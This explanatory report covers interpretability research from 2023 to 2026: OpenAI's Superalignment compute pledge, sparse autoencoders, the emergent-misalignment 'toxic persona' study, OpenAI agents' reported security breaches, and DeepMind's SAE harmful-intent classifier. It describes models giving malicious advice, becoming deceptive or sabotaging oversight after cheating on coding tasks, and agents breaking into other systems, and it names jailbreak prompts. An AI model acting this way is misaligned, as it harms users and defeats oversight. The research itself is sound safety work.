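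People would still need reasons to trust this automated researcher. The team planned to train it using other AI systems to help judge work too difficult for people to evaluate alone. The team would then automatically search the trained model for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal computations. Researchers would test these checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

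OpenAI planned to use interpretability to search the model's internals, which it called "automated interpretability", and had already begun this work. Two months before the announcement, the team's future leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had co-authored a paper that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of a smaller model. OpenAI also recognised that a future model might detect supervision during training and undermine it. Such a model could pass every test of its behaviour, so researchers would want a way to look inside it. But OpenAI didn't reserve any people or chips for interpretability in its announcement.

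Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, made Superalignment his main research focus. Leike, already head of alignment, posted that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Researchers from elsewhere in the company joined too. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI closed it.

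### What did "20%" mean?

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways on the same page. In the introduction, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence.

Both versions include the words "to date", so the pledge most naturally means a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it bought later. "Secured" is vaguer because it could include chips the company had on order. The longer version also leaves open how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years.

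Journalists reported the pledge differently from the start. The Decoder described it as 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote about the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future chips.

The team may not have known what to expect either. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never set clear metrics for the pledge. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Only one of Kahn's sources described this confusion, but it is consistent with the pledge's wording.

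These readings lead to very different amounts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 chips when it made the pledge and tripled its total every year. The table shows how the team's share would change if it kept 20 chips throughout, or five.

| Time since the pledge | OpenAI's total chips | Share if the team has 20 | Share if the team has 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20% | 5% |
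| 1 year | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 years | 900 | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 0.74% | 0.19% |

After three years, a fifth of the original computing power is less than 1% of the total (20/2,700 = 0.74%). A company growing this fast could meet the exact terms of its promise and still use almost all its chips for other things.

If OpenAI's total number of chips rises once a year, it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 chip-years over the four years, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. A fifth of that is 800 chip-years, while twenty chips a year comes to 80 and five a year to 20. The most generous reading therefore gives the team 40 times as much computing power as the least generous.

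Waiting would also let OpenAI meet the pledge with a smaller share of its chips. If it owed only 20 chip-years, it could provide all of them in the fourth year using 0.74% of that year's chips. Computing power that arrived so late would be of little use to a team with four years to solve the whole problem. The four years end in July 2027, so on this reading the pledge is not yet due.

When OpenAI announced the 20% pledge, Leike pointed out that "20% of compute is not a small amount", AIwire reported. For a team of 25, it would have been 0.8% of the company's computing power per person.

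### What the team actually received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team spoke to Kahn anonymously, and all said the team never had close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests, the sources said. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

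The sources didn't reveal how much compute the team received. The team lasted only ten months, so if the promise meant 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed it about 5% of the July 2023 total in that time. OpenAI could have provided that much and still been nowhere near 20%. The evidence is therefore strong that OpenAI fell short of what most people thought it had promised, but weaker that it broke the promise on every reading.

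The refusals are harder to explain away. If OpenAI's leaders had felt bound by the pledge, they could easily have started meeting it by granting the team's requests for more chips. But most teams at an AI company probably want more chips than they get, and Kahn doesn't say how often other teams were refused. Superalignment may have been treated no worse than they were, though the pledge was meant to ensure it was treated better.

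Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted as a board member to fire Altman. He left the board and never returned to work at OpenAI, though he didn't formally leave the company until May.

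Both accounts could be true. The team may have lacked enough chips from the start and then lost Sutskever, whom the sources described as the only person with the influence to argue for more. Some reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but the sources denied it. If the sources are right, the team had its most powerful leader for less than five of its ten months.

In December 2023, despite the shortage, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. But a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

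### The resignations and OpenAI's response

Several people left before the leaders did. William Saunders, who managed some of the interpretability researchers, resigned in February 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the only contributor OpenAI had named in its announcement besides the two leaders, also left. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had fired him for leaking information.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike posted "I resigned" almost immediately afterwards. Three days later Leike gave his reasons, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

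Leike's complaint, which said "sometimes," was milder than the account of Kahn's sources, who described routine refusals. But he made it under his own name, and he had run the team. The sources may include people who later spoke publicly, so their accounts may not be independent of his or of one another.

Sutskever was much kinder to the company, expressing confidence that it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). This is weak evidence that he was satisfied with how OpenAI had treated his team because, according to Kahn, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

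Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company needed to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interprets their reply as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it's quite different from Superalignment's, and it doesn't answer the complaint about chips.

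That summer, the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published a letter from senators asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% "of its computing resources" on AI safety research. OpenAI's original pledge was narrower, covering 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", for work on superintelligence alignment.

OpenAI also used the broader category in its answer. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the senators the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. On 1 August, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said the previous July.

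The original wording partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many other teams to contribute, so it never promised all the compute to Superalignment. However, it did promise the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described that work as an addition to its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's version, work on those products could count towards the 20%, so OpenAI could meet its target without giving any more chips to research on superintelligence.

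Saunders made the former employees' case to the Senate in September, writing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He had left three months before the team closed, so he had first-hand knowledge of most of its work but not of its final months.

### The interpretability researchers and the GPT-4 paper

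On 6 June 2024, OpenAI published its interpretability team's largest piece of research to date, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) credited the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", although the Superalignment team no longer existed by then.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. The usual penalty for having many features active also makes the strength of each active feature too small. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and simply kept the *k* strongest features, setting all the others to zero:

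*f* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *f* is the resulting list of strengths. Training then only has to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. Researchers can also choose *k* directly instead of adjusting the penalty until roughly the right number of features are active.

Many features in large SAEs also "die", or stop activating. In the team's tests, up to 90% of features died when nothing was done to prevent it. The researchers changed the SAE's starting weights and gave dead features an extra training task, helping to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. With these changes, only 7% of features died in the 16-million-feature SAE.

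That left about 15 million working features. An SAE Anthropic had described a few weeks earlier had 34 million features, but only 12 million of them worked. So despite its compute problems, OpenAI's group was working at roughly the same scale as its main rival.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a GPT-4 feature that responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Many other features had no clear meaning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) also missed some of what GPT-4 represents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

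OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model might need billions or even trillions of features. A billion is more than 60 times the size of this SAE. Progress on this kind of interpretability would therefore have required far more compute, and a team that couldn't get extra chips was badly placed to attempt it. The team must have had some compute, though, because it processed 40 billion tokens to train the SAE on GPT-4.

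Three of the paper's nine authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Sutskever and Leike left in the month before it came out, as Willison (2024) noted that day in *6th June 2024*. Jeffrey Wu had left by the time Goldman (2024) listed recent departures in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

The loss looks smaller among the people who did most of the research. The paper lists Leo Gao as primary contributor and Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Wu as core contributors. Of these four, only Wu is on Goldman's list.

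The list also includes Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Bills had also worked on the 2023 paper about neurons. Thirteen people co-wrote at least one of the two papers, and at least five of them had left by the end of August 2024: Saunders, Sutskever, Leike, Wu and Bills.

That is 38%, compared with nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff overall. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, gave Goldman the second figure, saying that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained. He had left in April, so he was relying partly on what he had heard since, and a few unreported departures could make the two rates equal. Still, there's no sign that interpretability researchers left at an unusually high rate.

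OpenAI reassigned the remaining Superalignment staff to other parts of the company. It hasn't published a list of who went where, but Goldman reports that, according to Kokotajlo, some moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The interpretability researchers evidently had some freedom to continue, because Gao and colleagues thank David Farhi for supporting their work after Leike and Sutskever left.

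The interpretability group was probably a small part of Superalignment. Without the two leaders, the GPT-4 paper has seven authors, four of whom did the core research. If all seven belonged to the team, interpretability made up between 16% (counting only those four) and 28% (counting all seven) of its 25 people. Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the group might have received only a modest share of the chips, since it would have had to split them with colleagues working on how to train and supervise future models.

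The episode is good evidence that OpenAI gave long-term alignment research less priority than it had promised. But Kahn doesn't report which projects the refused requests were for, so the episode doesn't show that the company valued interpretability less than the team's other work. The interpretability researchers lost their most senior supporter and their best claim to a large share of the company's chips. Enough of them stayed for OpenAI to continue the work, which Mossing later led.

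## What has OpenAI's interpretability work looked like since 2024?

OpenAI kept a dedicated interpretability team after it closed its Superalignment team. In 2025 the interpretability team found a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o that helps explain why bad training in one narrow area can make a model malicious in general. It also trained small models with circuits simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders explored buying the interpretability startup Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and in November they agreed to let Goodfire's researchers study OpenAI's models during training.

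### The team after Superalignment

Two of the people who did the core work on the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder (SAE) moved to new projects in 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour to personas and Leo Gao to sparse models. Mossing is the only person credited on both the personas paper and the sparse-models paper, so at least five people who did interpretability research at OpenAI that year are not among the six credited on the sparse-models paper.

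A forum post that introduced the sparse models in November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, opens with "My team at OpenAI", so the researchers were still working as a team then. Heidecke, one of the two safety leaders above the team, is an author on the persona paper, a small sign that a senior manager was paying attention to the work.

Under Superalignment, interpretability was meant to help check an automated alignment researcher. By late 2025, OpenAI had given it the more general purpose of improving oversight and providing early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour. The company described it as a complement to other safety methods, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

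### The toxic persona

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside the model.

They first checked whether code was a special case. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned whatever the field, while models trained on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

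Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd replies, which the grader excluded as incoherent. But subtle errors are also the ones a company is most likely to miss in its training data.

The effect appeared again when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some representation of a malicious character and that the rewards only had to bring it out. Consistent with this idea, the model's chain of thought after this training sometimes mentioned playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

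To find the character in the activations, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and calculated how much the average strength of each feature *j* had changed:

Δⱼ = mean(*f*ⱼ after) − mean(*f*ⱼ before)

They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most, about one in 2,100, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of them. Strong steering can turn a model's answers into nonsense, so they limited the steering strength to keep incoherent answers to 10% or less. Ten features stood out for producing malicious answers within this limit.

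The feature labelled "toxic persona" had the most control over misalignment. Adding its direction to the activations made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models with bad training. The suppression is the more convincing result. Among 1,000 candidates, a few might make a model misaligned just by disrupting it, but disruption wouldn't explain why subtracting the same direction repairs models trained on several kinds of bad advice.

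An SAE suited this search better than a probe, because the researchers didn't know in advance what had changed inside the model.

The toxic persona could also help researchers detect misalignment. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, sometimes before tests of the model's answers showed anything wrong. The misalignment could also be reversed with little training. A model trained on insecure code stopped being misaligned after training on only 200 good examples, about 3% of the number of bad ones.

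The results were weaker in more realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but they didn't become broadly malicious. Training on human-written data produced broad misalignment only if it also made the model slightly incoherent, or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. The most dramatic results therefore come from data that the researchers had a model write for the experiments. A company is more likely to encounter models that learn to cheat on coding tasks.

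Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested the explanation on four other models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They used SAEs to compare these open-weight models (models anyone can download) before and after misalignment training. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters used in jailbreaks became stronger, while features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal.

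Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from a model's original training data for text connected to these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Their work makes OpenAI's account considerably more credible because they used different models and work outside the company.

### Models built to be readable

SAEs miss some of what a trained model represents. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training new models to be easier to interpret.

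Their models have much the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and learned only from Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with no forced zeros and gradually increased their number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

An ordinary model can spread a concept over thousands of connections without penalty. A sparse model can use only a fixed number of connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place and connecting it to few others.

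The researchers tested this with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They trained an on-off switch for every part of the model, rewarding both solving the task and turning parts off. Parts that were off stayed at their average activation. The circuit only had to reach a set level of accuracy, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

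On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit made the model do badly at the task.

The quotation-closing circuit has 12 parts (individual neurons and channels) and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
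2. Ten layers later, an attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model then predicts the matching mark.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. That is few enough for a person to go through, but the diagram doesn't show what the other 32 do.

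A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, is even smaller, with seven parts and four connections. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 after ten tokens but 0.02 after a hundred. One open bracket gives 0.1 after ten tokens, so a long nested list can score lower than a short flat one.

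The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a neat diagram because the researchers used the circuit to predict the error before they saw it.

However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took one researcher about a day. They could explain less of the circuit that tracks a variable's type than of the other two. At a day per circuit, all 20 tasks would take one person about a month, and these tasks are tiny compared with what a commercial model does.

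Researchers also disagree about whether circuits like these are faithful, meaning that they show how the model does the task. A circuit could be easy to read and still misdescribe the model, for instance if freezing the other parts at their averages makes the model behave unnaturally. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a project funded by Pivotal Research, presents a hopeful view of reading such models even one weight at a time. It cites a critique from the same year, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

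### Why OpenAI can't build its products this way

Gao and colleagues wrote that sparse models are "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and will probably never match the most capable models. One reason for the inefficiency is that the training procedure still calculates a change for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that it then sets to zero. At that ratio, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs 10 billion in total.

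Enlarging a model without adding nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a more modest goal than a readable frontier model. The team hopes eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to learn from it how such systems think in general. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A sparse model may get more out of each working weight than an ordinary one, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the team's sparse models and GPT-3 is still enormous.

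The team also tried to make the method useful for existing models. It trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. It trained combinations of the two, which run partly on one model and partly on the other, to match the ordinary model's behavior. If this works at scale, researchers could study the sparse model in place of one already in use. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI calls the whole approach "a very ambitious bet".

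### The approach to Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI needed to explain the behaviour of much larger systems after its AI agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, staff rushed to understand what had happened, and leaders including Sam Altman spoke several times with Goodfire.

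Goodfire sells tools for seeing and changing what happens inside AI models. McGrath, the former Google DeepMind lead, founded it with two engineers, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam. He wanted to make interpretability "useful", according to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Goodfire's best-known product is Ember, a tool for interpretability research.

Goodfire's work in 2026 was close to what OpenAI needed. In February Goodfire announced new funding and published an account of how to collect activations from a model with a trillion parameters. In September Ai2, a nonprofit that develops open AI models, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's training data and tools to predict how training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes. OpenAI, whose agents have just broken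 into another company's systems, would like to be able to do the same.

OpenAI was considering buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The talks ended without a deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That could mean that Goodfire expected to do more good as an independent company, or to be worth more money.

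### What OpenAI and Goodfire agreed

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) would assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers and use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its main tasks are to monitor training runs, find out why they go wrong and help with alignment.

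The assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have. Mowshowitz quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI gives each assessor what it decides the project needs. Checkpoints are especially useful for interpretability because they allow the kind of before-and-after comparison that revealed the toxic persona.

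In September Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

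OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The limits on conversation probably matter less for Goodfire than for the others, because Goodfire will be working for OpenAI's researchers and would find it hard to do that without talking to them.

Those researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and OpenAI expects them to use the findings to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Apollo Research's arrangement is more like an inspection. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation is sending six people for four months, will issue public reports and can explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unflattering.

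Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks the deal "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. His description fits the published terms. Goodfire can be very useful as a contractor, but outsiders shouldn't expect it to tell them whether OpenAI's models are safe. It is also awkward that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has invested in Goodfire, whose staff will see the internals of OpenAI's models. The programme's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

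### Rising demand, or too little capacity?

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire shows that its leaders wanted more interpretability research than they had. Altman took part in the talks, and a price above $5 billion is far more than a research team costs, since it would pay for 10,000 years of an interpretability researcher's time at the top of OpenAI's advertised salary range.

That comparison overstates how much OpenAI valued the research, because OpenAI would probably have paid largely in shares, and the price also reflects investors' hopes for Goodfire's future. But it suggests that money was not the main obstacle to a larger team. Experienced interpretability researchers are scarce, and buying Goodfire would have brought OpenAI a group of them at once, along with software already built for very large models.

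The timing suggests that OpenAI also had too little capacity of its own. Its leaders went to Goodfire while their staff were struggling to explain the breaches, and they would have had less reason to seek outside help if the in-house team could already explain them. The sparse models were no help with systems of that size. The persona research was more relevant because it was done on GPT-4o, which OpenAI sold to the public, but finding one cause of misbehaviour in an experiment is much easier than monitoring every large training run.

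A more innocent explanation for bringing in outsiders is that people trust an independent assessment more than a company's own. This applies well to Apollo and METR, but it can't explain the attempt to buy Goodfire, because the purchase would have ended Goodfire's independence. It also fits poorly with an agreement under which Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Demand for interpretability research most likely grew faster than OpenAI's team could meet it. The breaches gave senior managers an urgent reason to want the research, and the company had not built up enough staff and tools beforehand. It may have neglected the work or failed to foresee how soon it would need it. OpenAI is still advertising for interpretability researchers, so it evidently doesn't intend to leave the work to Goodfire.

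## Why did Google DeepMind turn away from sparse autoencoders in 2025?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because simpler methods kept outperforming them on practical tasks. In March 2025 the team announced that it was putting fundamental research on SAEs aside "for the moment", but it continued its interpretability work and kept SAEs as a tool. By December it had also given up its earlier goal of reverse-engineering whole models and was choosing projects by how much they might help make advanced AI safe.

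### A year spent on SAEs

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly wanted to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and do more basic science on them. Its progress update that month covered seven small projects, six of them about SAEs. In one, the researchers tried Anthropic's new method for reducing the number of dead features, which did worse than the existing method until they adjusted it.

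Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so the team couldn't check an SAE against one. The team instead measured how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed to do so. It designed SAEs that scored better on these measures, but it was unclear how much the improvement mattered. An SAE with no error would have missed nothing, but every real SAE had some error, and the researchers couldn't tell from a smaller error what they could now use the SAE for.

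Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, doubted that he had learned much in the first half of 2024. By his account, progress came when the team asked what it could do with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of whether it was on track to decompose a model completely. If SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already be useful for something.

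### Testing SAEs on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might outperform other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the classifier's training data. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse.

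| | Training and familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (harmless ones) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", "cocky genius", a role-play set in a TV show, and an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words in the text; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for key words |
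| Number of prompts | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for testing | 3,850 |

The jailbreaks disguise a harmful request or pressure the model to comply with it. The rewordings keep the alarming text but make the request harmless, so a classifier that only looks for dangerous words will misclassify them.

The researchers ran all these prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and took its activations at layer 20. A linear probe could use all of the activations. The SAE classifier could use only *k* features, with *k* between one and 50:

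score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Here each *f* is the strength of one feature and each *w* is a weight learned in training. In one method, the researchers picked the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to check whether the SAE had lost relevant information.

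The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the team's 2024 public release. They had not been trained on the model's own conversations, which seemed to put them at an unfair disadvantage on a task about chat, so the researchers made a second version with extra training on chat data.

They had a specific reason to expect SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier can learn noise peculiar to its training examples, though with enough data it mostly won't. It can also learn shortcuts, such as a style of punctuation that happens to accompany harmful requests in one dataset, or real signs of harmful intent, which still work when the prompts change.

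A classifier limited to a few SAE features is less able than a linear probe to combine many weak spurious correlations. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a feature for each, the classifier should rely on those features instead and work better on new kinds of prompt.

The opposite happened. The scores below give the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reconstruction scores are calculated from the losses Smith and colleagues report, assuming they used the same measure.

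| What the classifier used | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (linear probe) | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Original SAE's reconstruction | About 0.998 | About 0.95 |
| Chat-trained SAE's reconstruction | About 0.998 | About 0.96 |
| One SAE feature | Worse; failed to fit even the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Near-perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

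A score of 0.95 means ranking one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the linear probe. The original SAE's loss was also about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones (0.048 against 0.0018), so it seems to have discarded the information that matters most when conditions change. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE classifiers and the linear probe.

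The linear probe scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to do better, so the experiment was more likely to reveal a weakness in them than a strength. The probe may also be less dependable than its score suggests. The score measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, not whether its alarm threshold suits new ones, which was the problem in *The Entanglement Wall*.

SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed formatting differences like this before the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

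Smith and colleagues weren't sure why SAEs performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some. It may also have features for the shortcuts, so that a classifier limited to a few features can rely on a shortcut as easily as on a real sign of harmful intent. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

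### What the team put aside

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it wasn't enough to change their plans. Other groups had also reported that SAEs did poorly at different kinds of probing, at making models forget dangerous knowledge and at steering. Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. But most of the clear successes were on narrow or contrived tasks, and the team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses for them should be easier to find.

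The team therefore gave lower priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs. It would still use them, particularly to investigate strange behaviour nobody could explain, and was open to returning to the research if someone made real progress on SAEs' flaws. In the meantime it planned to compare models with one another, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

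Google DeepMind's team thought SAEs and related methods were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon", and that researchers had probably put too much effort into them. This judgement also covered the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used in its study of Claude, published the same month.

### Was it a fair test?

Marks, the Anthropic researcher, thought the team was wrong to blame SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, Marks wouldn't expect a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a handful of human concepts. If they don't, that is a limit of interpretability in general, and a better SAE won't help.

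Marks suggested that a fairer test would let a person look through the features and rule out the ones that shouldn't matter. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that had learned to rely on gender, removing the gender-related features without using data that isolated gender. But someone later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected.

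The first answer is evidently by Nanda, since it refers to "my team". Nanda wrote there that the decision rested on many disappointing results, of which this experiment was only one. Nanda also argued that SAEs have to be useful for tasks people care about, so it counts against them if linear probes can detect harmful intent and SAEs can't, even if the reason is that harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model. Members of Nanda's team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

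Marks is right about the classifiers that used only a few features, and Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point by saying they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should do better. But the objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test. The probe in that test could use everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of concepts, and it still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE must have lost something useful.

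Marks also suggested that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version of it should be useful already. The Google DeepMind team was reaching a similar view. One person who had worked on the team's first experiments went further and wrote that they had become more doubtful about interpretability as a whole.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team set out its general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, and prefers those that suit interpretability researchers' skills, such as working with a model's internals and investigating odd behaviour without jumping to conclusions. The team also wants to measure its progress on existing models.

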